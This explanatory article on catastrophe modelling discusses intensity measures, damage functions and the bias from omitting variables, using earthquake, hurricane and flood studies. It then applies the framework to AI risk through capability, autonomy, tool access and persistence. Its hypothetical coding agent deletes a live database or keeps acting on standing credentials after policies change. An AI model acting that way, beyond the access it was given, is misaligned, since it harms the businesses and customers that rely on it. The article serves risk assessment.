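# Measuring AI hazard intensity with several variables: capability, autonomy, affordances and persistence

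## What an intensity measure does in a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model is a computer program that estimates the losses from rare, destructive events such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers use them because their own claims records are too short. A storm that could bankrupt a company may come once a century or less often. According to *Catastrophe Models (Property)*, a guide by NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, the first models date from the 1980s. Insurers adopted them after Hurricane Andrew caused 20 billion dollars of insured losses in 1992 and made several insurers insolvent. Modellers have since extended the approach to terrorism and cyber-attacks.

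Every catastrophe model needs an intensity measure, a quantity or set of quantities that describes how strong an event is. A hurricane model may use the peak wind speed at each house, and a flood model may use the depth of the water. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for artificial intelligence (AI) agents, recommends that the established modelling firms begin work on AI catastrophe scenarios. Anyone who models these scenarios in the same way has to choose an intensity measure for AI and decide whether a single quantity is enough.

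### From event to loss

Modellers divide the calculation into four parts. Hazard is how often events of each strength occur. Exposure is the buildings that could be hit, with their locations and values. Vulnerability is how much harm a building suffers at a given strength. A financial part then applies deductibles and policy limits to find what the insurer owes. *NatPar* (2026), a paper on modelling natural catastrophes, notes that this division lets a team update and check each part with its own data, and that exposure is often the part that changes fastest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2012 definition of a hazard, reproduced in BCcampus' *The Anatomy of Risk*, covers only physical events, but these can be human-induced as well as natural.

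Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of a widely used platform for running catastrophe models, describes how such a model works. The modeller first generates an event set, often 10,000 simulated years of storms under present-day conditions, and gives each storm a probability. For each storm the program computes a footprint, the value of the intensity measure at every point of a grid over the affected area. A vulnerability curve converts the value at each house into a mean damage ratio, the expected loss as a share of the house's value, such as its rebuilding cost. Neighbouring houses can suffer different damage in the same wind, so the program attaches a probability distribution to that ratio. Multiplying the ratio by the insured value gives the loss before policy terms. The program adds up the losses for all the houses to get the loss from one storm, and the modeller ranks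 the storms by loss to find how often losses exceed any given amount.

The intensity measure is all that passes from the hazard part to the vulnerability part, so whatever it leaves out cannot affect the estimated loss. In an example from the Oasis LMF documentation, a windstorm model may simulate the wind every 15 minutes over a storm of many hours, then store only the highest three-second gust at each location. Two storms with the same peak gust at a house therefore get the same damage estimate, even if one blew for two hours and the other for twelve. The modeller is assuming that the discarded detail would do little to improve a damage estimate based on peak gust.

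### The formula with one variable

Let $L$ be the loss and $\ell$ some amount that the insurer worries about. The annual rate of exceeding $\ell$ is the sum, over intensity levels, of the probability of such a loss at each level times the yearly rate of that level:

$$\lambda(L>\ell)=\sum_i P(L>\ell \mid x_i)\; r(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an intensity level, $r(x_i)$ is the number of events per year at that level, and $\lambda(L>\ell)$ is the average number of times a year that the loss exceeds $\ell$. The hazard part of the model gives the rates, and the vulnerability part gives the probabilities. The exposure part specifies which building the probabilities apply to and how much money is at stake.

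An insurer might want to know how often wind will do more than 75,000 dollars of damage to a wooden house that would cost 300,000 dollars to rebuild. The rates and probabilities in this example are invented. Winds of at least 74 miles per hour (mph) reach the house 0.074 times a year on average, winds of at least 96 mph 0.024 times, and winds of at least 130 mph 0.004 times. Engineers call this list of exceedance rates a hazard curve. Subtracting the second rate from the first, and the third from the second, gives a rate of 0.050 for winds of 74 to 96 mph and 0.020 for winds of 96 to 130 mph. The rate for winds of 130 mph or more is still 0.004. The example uses 85, 110 and 145 mph to represent the three bands.

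| Wind speed | Events per year | Probability of a loss above 75,000 dollars | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 mph | 0.050 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 110 mph | 0.020 | 0.15 | 0.0030 |
| 145 mph | 0.004 | 0.75 | 0.0030 |
| Sum | | | 0.0065 |

The house suffers a loss of this size 0.0065 times a year, or about once in 154 years. Winds around 85 mph are by far the most common but contribute almost nothing to this rate. Winds around 145 mph are a fifth as frequent as winds around 110 mph but five times as likely to cause such a loss, so the two contribute equally.

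Replacing the probability in the same sum with the mean damage ratio gives the expected loss per year. With ratios of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.55 at the three speeds, the total is 0.0056 of the house's value per year, or 1,680 dollars. The insurer must collect roughly that much each year to cover wind damage, before its own costs and any deductible.

Working models use many more levels. OpenQuake's *Classical PSHA-Based Risk Calculator*, part of an earthquake risk program, carries out this same multiplication and sum for a whole range of loss ratios, which yields a full curve of losses against their probabilities. Baker (2007), in *Probabilistic structural response assessment using vector-valued intensity measures*, writes it as an integral for earthquakes:

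$$\lambda_{EDP}(y)=\int G(y\mid im)\left|\frac{d\lambda_{IM}(im)}{d\,im}\right| d\,im$$

Baker's $EDP$ is a measure of the building's response, such as the largest sideways drift between two floors. $G(y \mid im)$ is the probability that this response exceeds $y$ at intensity $im$, and $\lambda_{IM}$ is the hazard curve. The slope of the hazard curve replaces the subtraction used for the wooden house.

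### Damage functions and damage surfaces

A damage function relates an intensity measure to the expected loss or probability of harm. The three probabilities in the table are points on one damage function, and the three mean damage ratios are points on another. Verisk, a firm that builds catastrophe models, describes the typical shape for a wood-frame house. Wind damage increases slowly until about 90 to 100 mph and then rises fast, whereas flood damage rises steeply once the water is deeper than about a foot and more slowly after three to five feet. Where the curve is steep, small errors in the intensity measure become large errors in the loss. Even the best instruments measure wind speed with an error of 5 to 10%, and Verisk estimates that this can throw the damage estimate off by 50 to 100%. Damage functions are also hard to build because data on damage is scarce, although data on hazards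 is usually plentiful.

An intensity measure is scalar if it consists of one number, such as peak wind speed, and vector-valued if it consists of several, such as peak wind speed, storm duration and storm surge (the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore) together. A damage function of two or more intensity variables is called a damage surface, because with two variables its graph is a surface. For example, at 110 mph the wooden house might have a 0.10 probability of a loss above 75,000 dollars if it stays dry, and 0.60 if the surge puts half a metre of water in it. A damage surface can represent both probabilities, whereas a damage function of wind speed alone gives only one at 110 mph. With a damage surface, the sum must run over every combination of wind and surge, so the hazard part of the model must supply their joint distribution, which is how often each combination occurs.

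Wind duration and storm surge both measurably affect hurricane damage. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Hurricane Wind-Induced Damage in Infrastructure Systems* (2021), expected damage depends on both wind speed and how long the wind stays above a critical speed. Massarra, Friedland and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Multi-Hazard Hurricane Data-Based Fragility Model for Residential Homes*, found that peak gust, surge depth and water speed were all significant predictors of a home's complete failure. Earthquake engineers also plot vulnerability as a surface over two properties of the ground motion, as Xu, Wen and Xie (2019) did for a tall concrete frame in *Development of vulnerability surface of high-rise RC frame by means of IDA*.

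The best-known hurricane scale, the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*, rates storms from 1 to 5 by one number, their maximum sustained wind speed. Earlier versions also tied particular surge and flooding effects to each category, but the US weather service dropped those in 2010, according to *NOAA National Weather Service to Use New Hurricane Wind Scale* (2010). It did so because wind speed was a poor guide to flooding. Researchers had noticed that the surge in a Category 2 storm could be much larger than in a Category 4 storm, as Popular Science's *What hurricane categories mean, and why we use them* recounts. The forecaster Michael Brennan defended the simpler scale to National Geographic, saying that surge varies widely and that the same rain does more harm on ground that is already wet, so neither fits a simple rating. Simplicity is a good reason to use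 one number in a public warning, but it matters less in a model that only a computer has to read.

A composite index combines several variables into one number by a fixed rule. In 2019, for example, the forecasting company AccuWeather introduced a six-point storm scale based on wind speed, flooding potential and other factors. Such an index is still scalar, so two storms with the same score sit at the same point on the damage function, whether the score comes mainly from wind or from water.

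### The same template for an AI system

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring what models can do. They object that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. Similarly, wind speed is an input to a hurricane model, which also needs data on the exposed houses and a damage function to estimate losses.

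Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on its billing service. The agent is an AI system that reads code, edits files, runs tests and uses the results to choose its next step. Exposure is whatever the agent's actions can reach, such as customers' payment records and the businesses that rely on the service. Vulnerability is how much harm those would suffer from a harmful event of a given strength. If the agent deletes a database, the company may lose an afternoon if it has good backups, or go out of business if it has none. Hazard is how often harmful events of each strength occur. Capability, autonomy, affordances and persistence are candidates for describing that strength, or intensity.

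Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, as shown by its performance on tasks. The company's agent may be able to make only one-line bug fixes, or it may be able to rewrite the payment code and find the security holes in it.

Autonomy is how far the deployed system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. An engineer may read every change a coding agent makes before it goes live, or the agent may release its own code without review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates autonomy from the skill with which a system uses it, since a company can give broad permissions to an agent that does long tasks badly.

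Affordances are the tools, permissions, credentials, network connections and resources that a deployment gives the system. For example, an agent may work on a copy of the code in a sealed test environment, or it may have the password to the live database. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) links affordances to capability with the example of an AI system that knows how to use email but cannot do so without access to an email account. Sienicki and Sienicki call this variable "access" and note that identical models can have different risk profiles because their access differs.

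Persistence is how long a system keeps running and keeps its memory or state across steps and sessions. An agent may stop after fixing one bug, or it may run for months and carry its notes and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Credentials can also persist. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, regard that as a different kind of risk, because an agent with standing permission to change live systems may keep acting after the policies or assumptions behind the permission have changed.

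The company can change any one of these without changing the others. It can hand over the database password and keep the same model, or install a stronger model under the old permissions. Zhu and Cai complain that people use the phrase "more agentic" for several such changes, none of which implies the others: a stronger model, richer software around it, a longer-lived task, or a more consequential environment.

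The comparison with wind is imperfect because a gust at a house is already part of the destructive event, while the four variables describe a system that may never do any harm. Whether the coding agent does harm also depends on its propensity, which is how likely it is to take a harmful action that it is able and permitted to take, and on the pathway, which is one specified route from an AI system to a harm. If a criminal is steering the agent, its autonomy may hardly matter. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that a system with little autonomy can still assist a harmful user.

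Capability is the obvious choice for a single measure of AI hazard intensity, since developers already measure it. By the condition Baker states for earthquakes, it would be enough if the other variables had no effect on the response at a given level of capability. Practitioners accept a weaker condition. Verisk suggests that separate damage functions for wind, debris and rain may not be worth the trouble when the three are well correlated and demanding to model. Whether autonomy, affordances and persistence correlate that closely with capability depends on how companies deploy AI systems.

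The drawback of adding variables is easier to foresee. Three wind speeds required three probabilities of loss. Adding three surge depths would raise that to nine, and each combination also needs a yearly rate. Hurricane modellers can estimate some of these figures from decades of claims. AI has little loss history, so experts will have to estimate many of them, and each further variable adds to the number of judgments they have to make.

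## How leaving out a variable biases the estimate

In the invented example of the wooden house, a 110 mph wind has a 0.15 probability of causing a loss above 75,000 dollars. That probability is 0.10 if the house stays dry and 0.60 if surge floods it. These figures are consistent only if surge floods the house in one in ten 110 mph winds, since 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.15.

Suppose the modeller took the 0.15 from claims in a district where that proportion holds, and now applies it to a house nearer the shore, where four in ten of these winds bring surge. The true probability there is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.30, twice the figure in the model. Even if every wind speed and claim is correct, the estimate is wrong because the share of storms with surge differs between the two places. A model of wind speed alone leaves out that share, so checking its inputs would not reveal the error. Baker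 derives this error for earthquakes, and the same steps apply to any hazard with a second variable.

### The two-variable formula and the hidden substitution

Let $x_i$ be a level of the first variable, as before, and let $z_j$ be a level of the second. The rate at which losses exceed $\ell$ is now a sum over every combination:

$$\lambda(L>\ell)=\sum_i\sum_j P(L>\ell \mid x_i,z_j)\;p(z_j\mid x_i)\;r(x_i)$$

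The new factor, $p(z_j \mid x_i)$, is the conditional distribution of the second variable given the first. It is the share of events at level $x_i$ in which the second variable has the value $z_j$. For the house near the shore, it is the 0.4 of 110 mph winds that bring surge. Multiplying it by $r(x_i)$ gives the yearly rate of each combination, which is the joint distribution that a damage surface requires. Winds of this strength come 0.020 times a year, so 0.008 of them are wet and 0.012 dry. They contribute 0.008 × 0.60 + 0.012 × 0.10 = 0.0060 losses a year, where the one-variable table had 0.0030. (Baker's version has integrals in place of the sums.)

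A modeller who uses only $x$ still needs a loss probability at each level. The usual way to get one is to collect cases at level $x_i$, such as damaged houses, simulated buildings or test runs, and count the fraction with a loss above $\ell$. Each of those cases has some value of $z$, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In a large sample the fraction therefore comes out as

$$\tilde P(L>\ell\mid x_i)=\sum_j P(L>\ell\mid x_i,z_j)\;\tilde p(z_j\mid x_i)$$

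where $\tilde p(z_j \mid x_i)$ is the share of cases *in the sample* with the value $z_j$. Putting this fraction into the one-variable formula gives

$$\tilde\lambda(L>\ell)=\sum_i\sum_j P(L>\ell \mid x_i,z_j)\;\tilde p(z_j\mid x_i)\;r(x_i)$$

This is the two-variable formula with one factor changed: the sample's mix has taken the place of the real one. The modeller never chose that mix and may not know what it is. Subtracting the correct rate leaves the error:

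$$\tilde\lambda-\lambda=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_j P(L>\ell\mid x_i,z_j)\,\big[\tilde p(z_j\mid x_i)-p(z_j\mid x_i)\big]$$

Sample size does not appear in this expression, so collecting ten times as many cases with the same mix makes the estimate more precise but leaves the bias unchanged.

Baker draws two remedies from the comparison. The modeller can keep the second variable, estimate the loss probability for each combination, and take $p(z_j \mid x_i)$ from the hazard part of the model. If the second variable explains some of the scatter in the results, including it also reduces the number of simulations needed for a given precision. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the one-variable model and choose or reweight the cases so that the sample's mix equals the real mix at every level of $x$. Both remedies require finding out how often each value of the second variable really occurs, so matching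 the sample simplifies the damage function but saves no work on the hazard side.

### Epsilon: an omission that overstates the risk

Baker and Cornell (2005), in *A vector-valued ground motion intensity measure consisting of spectral acceleration and epsilon*, measured the error for a seven-storey concrete building from the 1960s in Van Nuys, California. Their first variable was spectral acceleration, the peak acceleration that a ground motion would produce in a simple oscillator with the same natural period as the building, 0.8 seconds. Their second was epsilon, the number of standard deviations, on a logarithmic scale, by which a recording's spectral acceleration was above or below the value that seismologists' equations predict from the earthquake's magnitude and distance.

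Epsilon helps predict damage because it indicates how the shaking is spread over different periods. A recording that is unusually strong at 0.8 seconds is generally less unusual at other periods, so it has a peak at 0.8 seconds. Buildings also respond to shaking at shorter periods, and as damage makes them less stiff, they sway more slowly and respond to longer periods too. If engineers scale two recordings to the same acceleration at 0.8 seconds, the one with the peak tends to be weaker at other periods and to do less damage.

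Baker and Cornell chose 40 recordings of Californian earthquakes, with magnitudes from 5.7 to 7.3, without regard to epsilon. They scaled each recording to 16 levels of spectral acceleration, from 0.1 to 2.4 times the acceleration of gravity, and used each scaled recording to shake a computer model of the building. For each run they noted the largest sideways drift between two adjacent floors as a fraction of the storey height. They counted a run as a collapse if the drift passed 10% or the calculation broke down.

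At each level they fitted two regressions. A logistic regression gave the probability of collapse as a function of epsilon:

$$P(\text{collapse}\mid x,\varepsilon)=\frac{e^{\beta_0+\beta_1\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\beta_0+\beta_1\varepsilon}}$$

For the runs without a collapse, they used linear regression to model the logarithm of the drift as $\beta_2+\beta_3\varepsilon$ plus a random error. They refitted the coefficients at every level of spectral acceleration, so the effect of epsilon could differ between weak and strong shaking. Holding spectral acceleration fixed also let them separate its effect from that of epsilon, which is otherwise hard because the two rise together in natural recordings.

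Predicted drift was 34% higher at an epsilon of 0 than at 1.5, taking the median across the 13 levels that Baker and Cornell report. The earthquake's magnitude had a smaller effect, with a 16% difference between magnitudes 6.5 and 7, and its distance had no detectable effect. The statistical evidence for epsilon was moderate. The median p-value, the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if epsilon had no effect, was 0.05 for drift and 0.14 for collapse. All 13 fits use the same 40 recordings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 13 separate experiments would be. The physical explanation and the results for other buildings strengthen the case.

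The effect on the yearly collapse rate depends on which values of epsilon occur at the site. Strong shaking there mostly has a high epsilon. Haselton, Baker and colleagues (2011), in *Accounting for Ground Motion Spectral Shape Characteristics in Structural Collapse Assessment*, explain this with a site near a single fault that ruptures every 200 years. Shaking that occurs only once in 2,475 years must be among the strongest 8% of motions from those ruptures, which puts it about 1.4 standard deviations above the prediction. Recordings picked without regard to epsilon average about zero. An engineer who scales up these recordings to represent rare shaking is therefore testing the building with motions harsher than real ones at the same spectral acceleration.

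When Baker and Cornell included epsilon, their estimate of the Van Nuys building's yearly collapse rate fell by 43%, so the one-variable estimate had been about 1.75 times too high. They repeated the comparison on 15 simpler frame models of 3 to 15 storeys, with a different set of 40 recordings. One stiff frame had no chance of collapse at that site under either method. For the others, the estimated rate fell by between 5% and 99%. The median fall across all 16 buildings was about half.

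Haselton and colleagues found a much larger error in a modern eight-storey frame in northern Los Angeles. They tested it at a level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, for which the site's typical epsilon is 1.7. They estimated a 29% probability of collapse using 78 general recordings, but only 0.5% using 20 recordings whose average epsilon was 1.7. Over all levels of shaking, ignoring epsilon overstated the yearly collapse rate 23-fold.

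The type of building probably explains part of the gap between 1.75 and 23. Modern frames can bend a long way before they fail, so shaking at longer periods affects them more. Haselton and colleagues found that each unit of epsilon raised the shaking needed for collapse by about 32% on average among 65 modern frames, and by about 20% among 26 frames in the style of 1967. Modern frames also tend to collapse only in very rare shaking, where the sample's epsilon differs most from the site's.

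The two remedies gave similar answers in both studies that compared them. Haselton and colleagues kept their 78 general recordings and corrected the result with a regression on epsilon, which lowered the collapse probability from 29% to 2.4%. The yearly collapse rates from the correction and from the matched recordings differed by a factor of 2, which is small compared with the factor of 23. For the Van Nuys building, Baker tried regressing on epsilon, reweighting the recordings and selecting new ones. All three methods lowered the estimated rate of large drifts by roughly similar amounts.

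### Duration: an omission that understates the risk

An engineer who ignores epsilon wastes money on strengthening buildings that are safer than estimated. But the formula doesn't guarantee that leaving out a variable will err on the safe side. Chandramohan, Baker and Deierlein (2016), in *Impact of hazard-consistent ground motion duration in structural collapse risk assessment*, studied how long the shaking lasts, which matters because each cycle of heavy shaking can further weaken a damaged frame. They simulated an eight-storey concrete frame designed for Seattle under 100 recordings at each of eight levels of shaking.

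One group of recordings matched both the durations and the strength at each period that seismologists expect at the site, while the control group matched only the strength. Engineers usually draw recordings from a database of shallow earthquakes in the Earth's crust, most of which are short. In the Pacific Northwest, much of the danger comes from very large earthquakes on the boundary between two tectonic plates. Their strong shaking would last about 30 seconds in Seattle, compared with about 5 seconds for a crustal earthquake. Chandramohan and colleagues then repeated the exercise for the same building in two other cities.

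| City | Share of strong shaking from plate-boundary earthquakes | Collapses per 100,000 years, duration ignored | Collapses per 100,000 years, duration matched | Error from ignoring duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 35% | 3.8 | 5.4 | −29% |
| Eugene | 93% | 2.9 | 7.2 | −59% |
| San Francisco | 0% | 14 | 15 | −7% |

The building is the same in every row, so duration has the same effect on it throughout. The gap between the durations in the database and those at the site varies from row to row. In San Francisco the gap almost disappears, because crustal earthquakes cause nearly all the strong shaking there. The Seattle figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 16 percentage points, but the pattern across the three cities fits the formula.

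### Tool access left out of a model of AI harm

Tests that estimate the harm from an AI system also sample a particular mix of conditions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists "distributional validity" among the requirements for a useful safety test, meaning that the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) object that many safety tests use a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", and they replay real users' conversations instead. The mix also includes the tools and permissions that the system has during the test.

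In an invented example, a developer's coding agents all run on models of the same capability. An agent with narrow tool access, such as access to a sealed copy of the code, has a 0.01 probability of causing serious harm in a year. An agent with broad access, including the password to the live database, has a 0.20 probability. The developer mostly tests agents with narrow access, while most customers grant broad access.

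| Tool access | Probability of harm | Share of tests | Share of deployments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.01 | 90% | 40% |
| Broad | 0.20 | 10% | 60% |
| Average probability of harm | | 0.029 | 0.124 |

Out of 1,000 test agents, 9 of the 900 with narrow access and 20 of the 100 with broad access cause harm, for a total of 29. Out of 1,000 deployed agents, 4 with narrow access and 120 with broad access cause harm, for a total of 124. An analyst whose damage function includes only capability would enter 0.029 at this capability level, about a quarter of the deployed rate of 0.124.

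With only two kinds of access, the error is the product of two differences. Broad access raises the probability of harm by 0.19, and the share of agents with broad access is 0.50 higher in deployment than in the tests. Their product is 0.095, the gap between the test estimate of 0.029 and the deployment risk of 0.124. The sign of the error depends on whether broad access is more common in deployment or in the tests. A developer who tested only agents with broad access would get 0.20 and overstate the risk. Similarly, testers who choose prompts because they tend to cause failures will usually overstate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

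The omission can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model has the same capability but a different propensity, and causes harm with probability 0.03 under narrow access and 0.08 under broad access. It looks worse than the first model in the developer's tests, at 0.035 against 0.029, but causes harm about half as often in deployment, at 0.060 against 0.124. Multiplying every test result by four would not correct the order, because each model needs a different correction.

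The mix of deployments also changes over time. If 90% of customers gave models only narrow access last year and 40% do this year, the average probability of harm rises from 0.029 to 0.124 with no change in any model's capability. An analyst with a two-variable model only has to update the shares. One who relied on matching has to reweight the old tests or run new ones, and one who used neither method will see a rise in harm that capability cannot explain.

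Matching the sample gives the correct average probability for deployed agents, 0.124, but each agent's own probability is either 0.01 or 0.20. An insurer who based every premium on the average would collect enough in total at first. However, customers with narrow access would be paying about twelve times their expected losses and would have good reason to leave. The insurer would keep the customers with broad access, at a price about 40% too low. To price individual policies, or to decide whether to take the database password away from an agent, the analyst needs the second variable.

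### When the omission is harmless

The error is zero under Baker's condition, that the second variable has no effect at a given level of the first. Engineers call an intensity measure that meets this condition sufficient, a criterion that Luco and Cornell (2007) introduced in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*. Capability is unlikely to be sufficient for a coding agent that might delete a database. It is more likely to be sufficient for harm that comes from the text itself, as when a criminal asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email.

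An intensity measure is rarely fully sufficient. Jalayer, Beck and Zareian (2012), in *Information-Based Relative Sufficiency of Some Alternative Ground Motion Intensity Measures*, write that a perfectly sufficient measure would be as informative about a building's drift as the complete record of the shaking, and they doubt that one number or a few could achieve that. They therefore compare measures by how much each reduces the uncertainty about the drift. For a frame of the Van Nuys building, peak ground acceleration gave 1.33 bits less information than spectral acceleration, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their first calculation averaged over 30 recordings, and they warn that it may be too crude because those recordings were not a random sample of the shaking at the site. An unrepresentative sample can distort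 the check on whether a variable matters, as well as the loss estimate.

Most earlier studies concluded that the duration of earthquake shaking did not affect peak structural deformation, which Chandramohan and colleagues attribute partly to samples made up mostly of short recordings. Similarly, a developer that gives every agent it tests the same narrow tool access will find no effect of tool access, because it never varied.

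The omission is also harmless if the second variable has the same mix in the sample as in reality, however strongly it affects the loss. San Francisco comes close to this case, as would a developer whose test agents had broad access 60% of the time. The mixes have to match at each level of the first variable that contributes much to the total, because the real mix can change with the level. For example, epsilon rises with the strength of the shaking, and customers may give their most capable agents the broadest access.

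Verisk's advice about well-correlated variables depends on the same correlation holding in the tests as in real use. If access always rose with capability in both, a statistical model that used only capability would work well. Testers can easily break that link. Scaling up Baker and Cornell's recordings removed the natural connection between strong shaking and high epsilon. A laboratory does much the same when it tests its most capable AI model in a sealed environment with no live credentials.

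Errors can also cancel when a sample contains too many cases of one harmful kind and too few of another, but a modeller who has not recorded the second variable cannot know that this has happened. It is safer to make sure the error is in a known direction. If broad access is never less dangerous than narrow access, testing every agent with broad access gives an upper bound, here 0.20 against a true average of 0.124. This bound may be good enough for deciding which systems need closer study, but it would be about 60% too high as a basis for premiums.

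## What extra variables have gained in hurricane and flood models

A variable can affect the loss without improving predictions of it. Modellers have to find its value at each house and estimate its effect from a limited number of damaged buildings, and both steps introduce errors. Earthquake engineers avoid much of this problem by simulating how buildings respond to shaking they choose. Hurricane and flood modellers rely more on records of real events, so their results are a harder test of whether a second variable is worth adding.

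### Adding up wind damage over a storm

Hurricane Emily struck the Mexican island of Cozumel in July 2005 with winds of 135 mph. Hurricane Wilma followed three months later with winds of about 140 mph and a similar path over the Yucatán Peninsula. Wilma caused about 2.75 billion dollars of damage there, while Emily caused less than 630 million, even counting its later landfall in northern Mexico. *The Role of Wind Duration in Damage Estimation* (Jain, 2010) attributes much of the difference to duration, because Emily crossed the peninsula in under six hours and Wilma battered it for most of two days. Wilma was also slightly larger and Emily passed slightly further south, so comparing the two storms does not isolate the effect of duration.

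Jain, an engineer at AIR Worldwide (now Verisk), had better evidence from insurance claims. Among Florida counties where several recent storms had brought winds of 40 to 60 mph, the average damage ratio was clearly higher where damaging winds had lasted more than ten hours. However, Jain does not give the number of claims or measure how much duration improved AIR's loss predictions, and AIR was selling a model that included duration.

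The physical reasons why duration matters are easier to accept. Gusts load and unload a roof fastener thousands of times, and the force needed to break it falls as the number of cycles rises. A longer storm also gives rain more time to get in and debris more chances to hit a window. In Jain's calculation, a window with a 1% chance of being hit each hour in 80 mph winds has a 5% chance of being hit over five hours and a 14% chance over fifteen. At 120 mph, where the hourly chance is 5%, those chances rise to 23% and 54%. The calculation holds the amount of debris constant, although long storms create more of it.

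AIR's model steps through the storm instead of reading the damage off its peak speed. At each step it looks up the damage ratio for the current wind speed and applies it only to the part of the building's value that is still undamaged. If $d_t$ is the damage ratio at step $t$ and the storm has $n$ steps, the total is

$$D = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-d_t)$$

Suppose a passing storm damages 1%, 3%, 5%, 3% and 1% (invented ratios) of what remains of a house in five successive hours. The undamaged share is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.876, so the damage is 12.4%. If the storm stalls and the peak lasts five hours instead of one, the damage is 28.6%. A damage function based only on peak wind speed would give the same damage for both storms.

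The formula also fits Jain's observation that duration matters most at low to moderate wind speeds. At a damage rate of 1% an hour, ten hours do almost ten times as much damage as one. At 40% an hour, ten hours do only two and a half times as much, because little of the house is left to damage.

This method accounts for duration without a damage surface. The hazard part of the model has to supply wind speeds through the whole storm, but the modeller still needs only one damage ratio for each speed. These ratios have to be lower than those in an ordinary damage function, which is based on whole storms and so already includes the average effect of their duration. Applying that function every hour would count the effect many times over.

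A weakness of the formula is that it ignores the order of the wind speeds and treats the undamaged part of the house as if it were always as strong as new. A real house may lose a window early and then lose its roof in a wind that the intact house would have survived.

Hazus, the loss-estimation program of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, accounts for storm duration by simulating such failures. Its developers represented a house as a set of parts, such as roof panels, roof-to-wall connections and windows, and gave each part a randomly drawn strength. They then simulated storms and compared the wind load on each part with its strength at every time step. When a window breaks, wind entering the house pushes up on the roof, making it more likely to fail at the next step. The wind also changes direction as the storm passes, so a longer storm exposes more parts of the house to high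 loads.

Hazus users mostly don't see this detail, because the developers averaged the simulated losses at each peak gust speed. The resulting damage function depends only on gust speed and accounts for duration only through the mix of storms in the simulations. By the formula for omitted variables, its estimates will be right on average where real storms have the same mix, but too low for a storm like Wilma.

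### The hurricane study that cut the error to 7 billion dollars

*Enhancing North Atlantic Hurricane Damage Prediction*, a conference abstract by Vessey, Baker and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger gain. The root-mean-square error in predicting damage from US hurricanes fell from over 35 billion dollars with the Saffir-Simpson scale to 7 billion with their new model. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual losses, so a few very costly storms dominate it. The same team gives the details in a journal paper, *Combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability data* (2026), so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

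Vessey and colleagues collected losses for 106 US landfalls between 1979 and 2024 and adjusted them to 2024 levels of prices, wealth and housing. Their best model combines the air pressure at the centre of the storm at landfall (lower in stronger storms), the greatest accumulation of rain, and the estimated percentage of buildings damaged within the area of hurricane-force winds in the first 12 hours after landfall.

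That third quantity is close to a small catastrophe model. Vessey and colleagues applied a damage function to a satellite-based map of building density, with no damage below about 46 mph and half the value lost at about 161 mph. The quantity therefore includes the storm's wind speed and size, the number of buildings in its path and their assumed vulnerability. Because it added exposure and vulnerability information to the model, the fall in error cannot be credited to intensity variables alone.

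The size of the fall also depends on the method. To get the $35.6 billion figure, Vessey and colleagues ranked the storms by wind speed and gave each the actual loss with the same rank. The top-ranked storm therefore received the loss of Hurricane Katrina, the costliest storm, whether or not it did much damage. Other methods gave much smaller differences between using one variable and using several.

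| Variables | Method | Error (billion dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind speed | Matching ranks | 35.6 |
| Central pressure | Matching ranks | 26.4 |
| Pressure, rain and building damage | Matching weighted ranks | 7.0 |
| Wind speed | Straight line | 17.6 |
| Saffir-Simpson category | Straight line | 17.1 |
| Best combination of variables | Linear regression | 17.1 |
| Best combination of variables | Random forest | 18.7 |

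A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data repeatedly. Vessey and colleagues tested the forest and the several-variable regression by predicting each storm from a model fitted to the other 105. They did not do this for the weighted ranks, arguing that the method needs no training data. But they searched for the weights, between −10 and 10, that gave the smallest error on these same 106 storms, which is a form of training. Some of the fall to 7 billion is probably overfitting, meaning that the weights fit chance features of these storms.

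By the stricter test, the regression on several variables had the same error as a straight line fitted to the Saffir-Simpson category. The line probably had a slight advantage, since Vessey and colleagues appear to have fitted and scored it on the same storms. The extra information about storms and buildings helped a good deal in ranking storms by loss, but much less in predicting the size of the largest losses. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 when the two orderings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.87 for the regression and 0.53 for the category.

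Part of the gain came from replacing a variable. Using central pressure alone instead of wind speed alone raised the rank correlation from 0.54 to 0.78 and cut the rank-matching error by about a quarter. Pressure is a better single measure of potential damage because it depends on the storm's size as well as its strongest wind.

Adding only intensity variables has a more mixed record. Vessey and colleagues describe a 2021 scale by Bloemendaal and others that combines wind speed, surge and rainfall. It matched historical losses better than the Saffir-Simpson scale but moved Hurricane Sandy only from category 1 to category 2. Sandy caused about 70 billion dollars of damage in 2012, partly because it flooded one of the most densely built coasts in the country.

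### Flow velocity and the type of flood damage

Flow velocity is the obvious variable to add to depth in a flood model, since fast water can knock down a wall that still water would only soak. In *Is flow velocity a significant parameter in flood damage modelling?*, Kreibich, Piroth and colleagues (2009) tested whether velocity matters for damage, using records from the August 2002 flood in five towns and cities in eastern Germany. They used computer simulations of the flood to estimate depth and velocity around each damaged property, then calculated how strongly each was rank-correlated with several kinds of damage.

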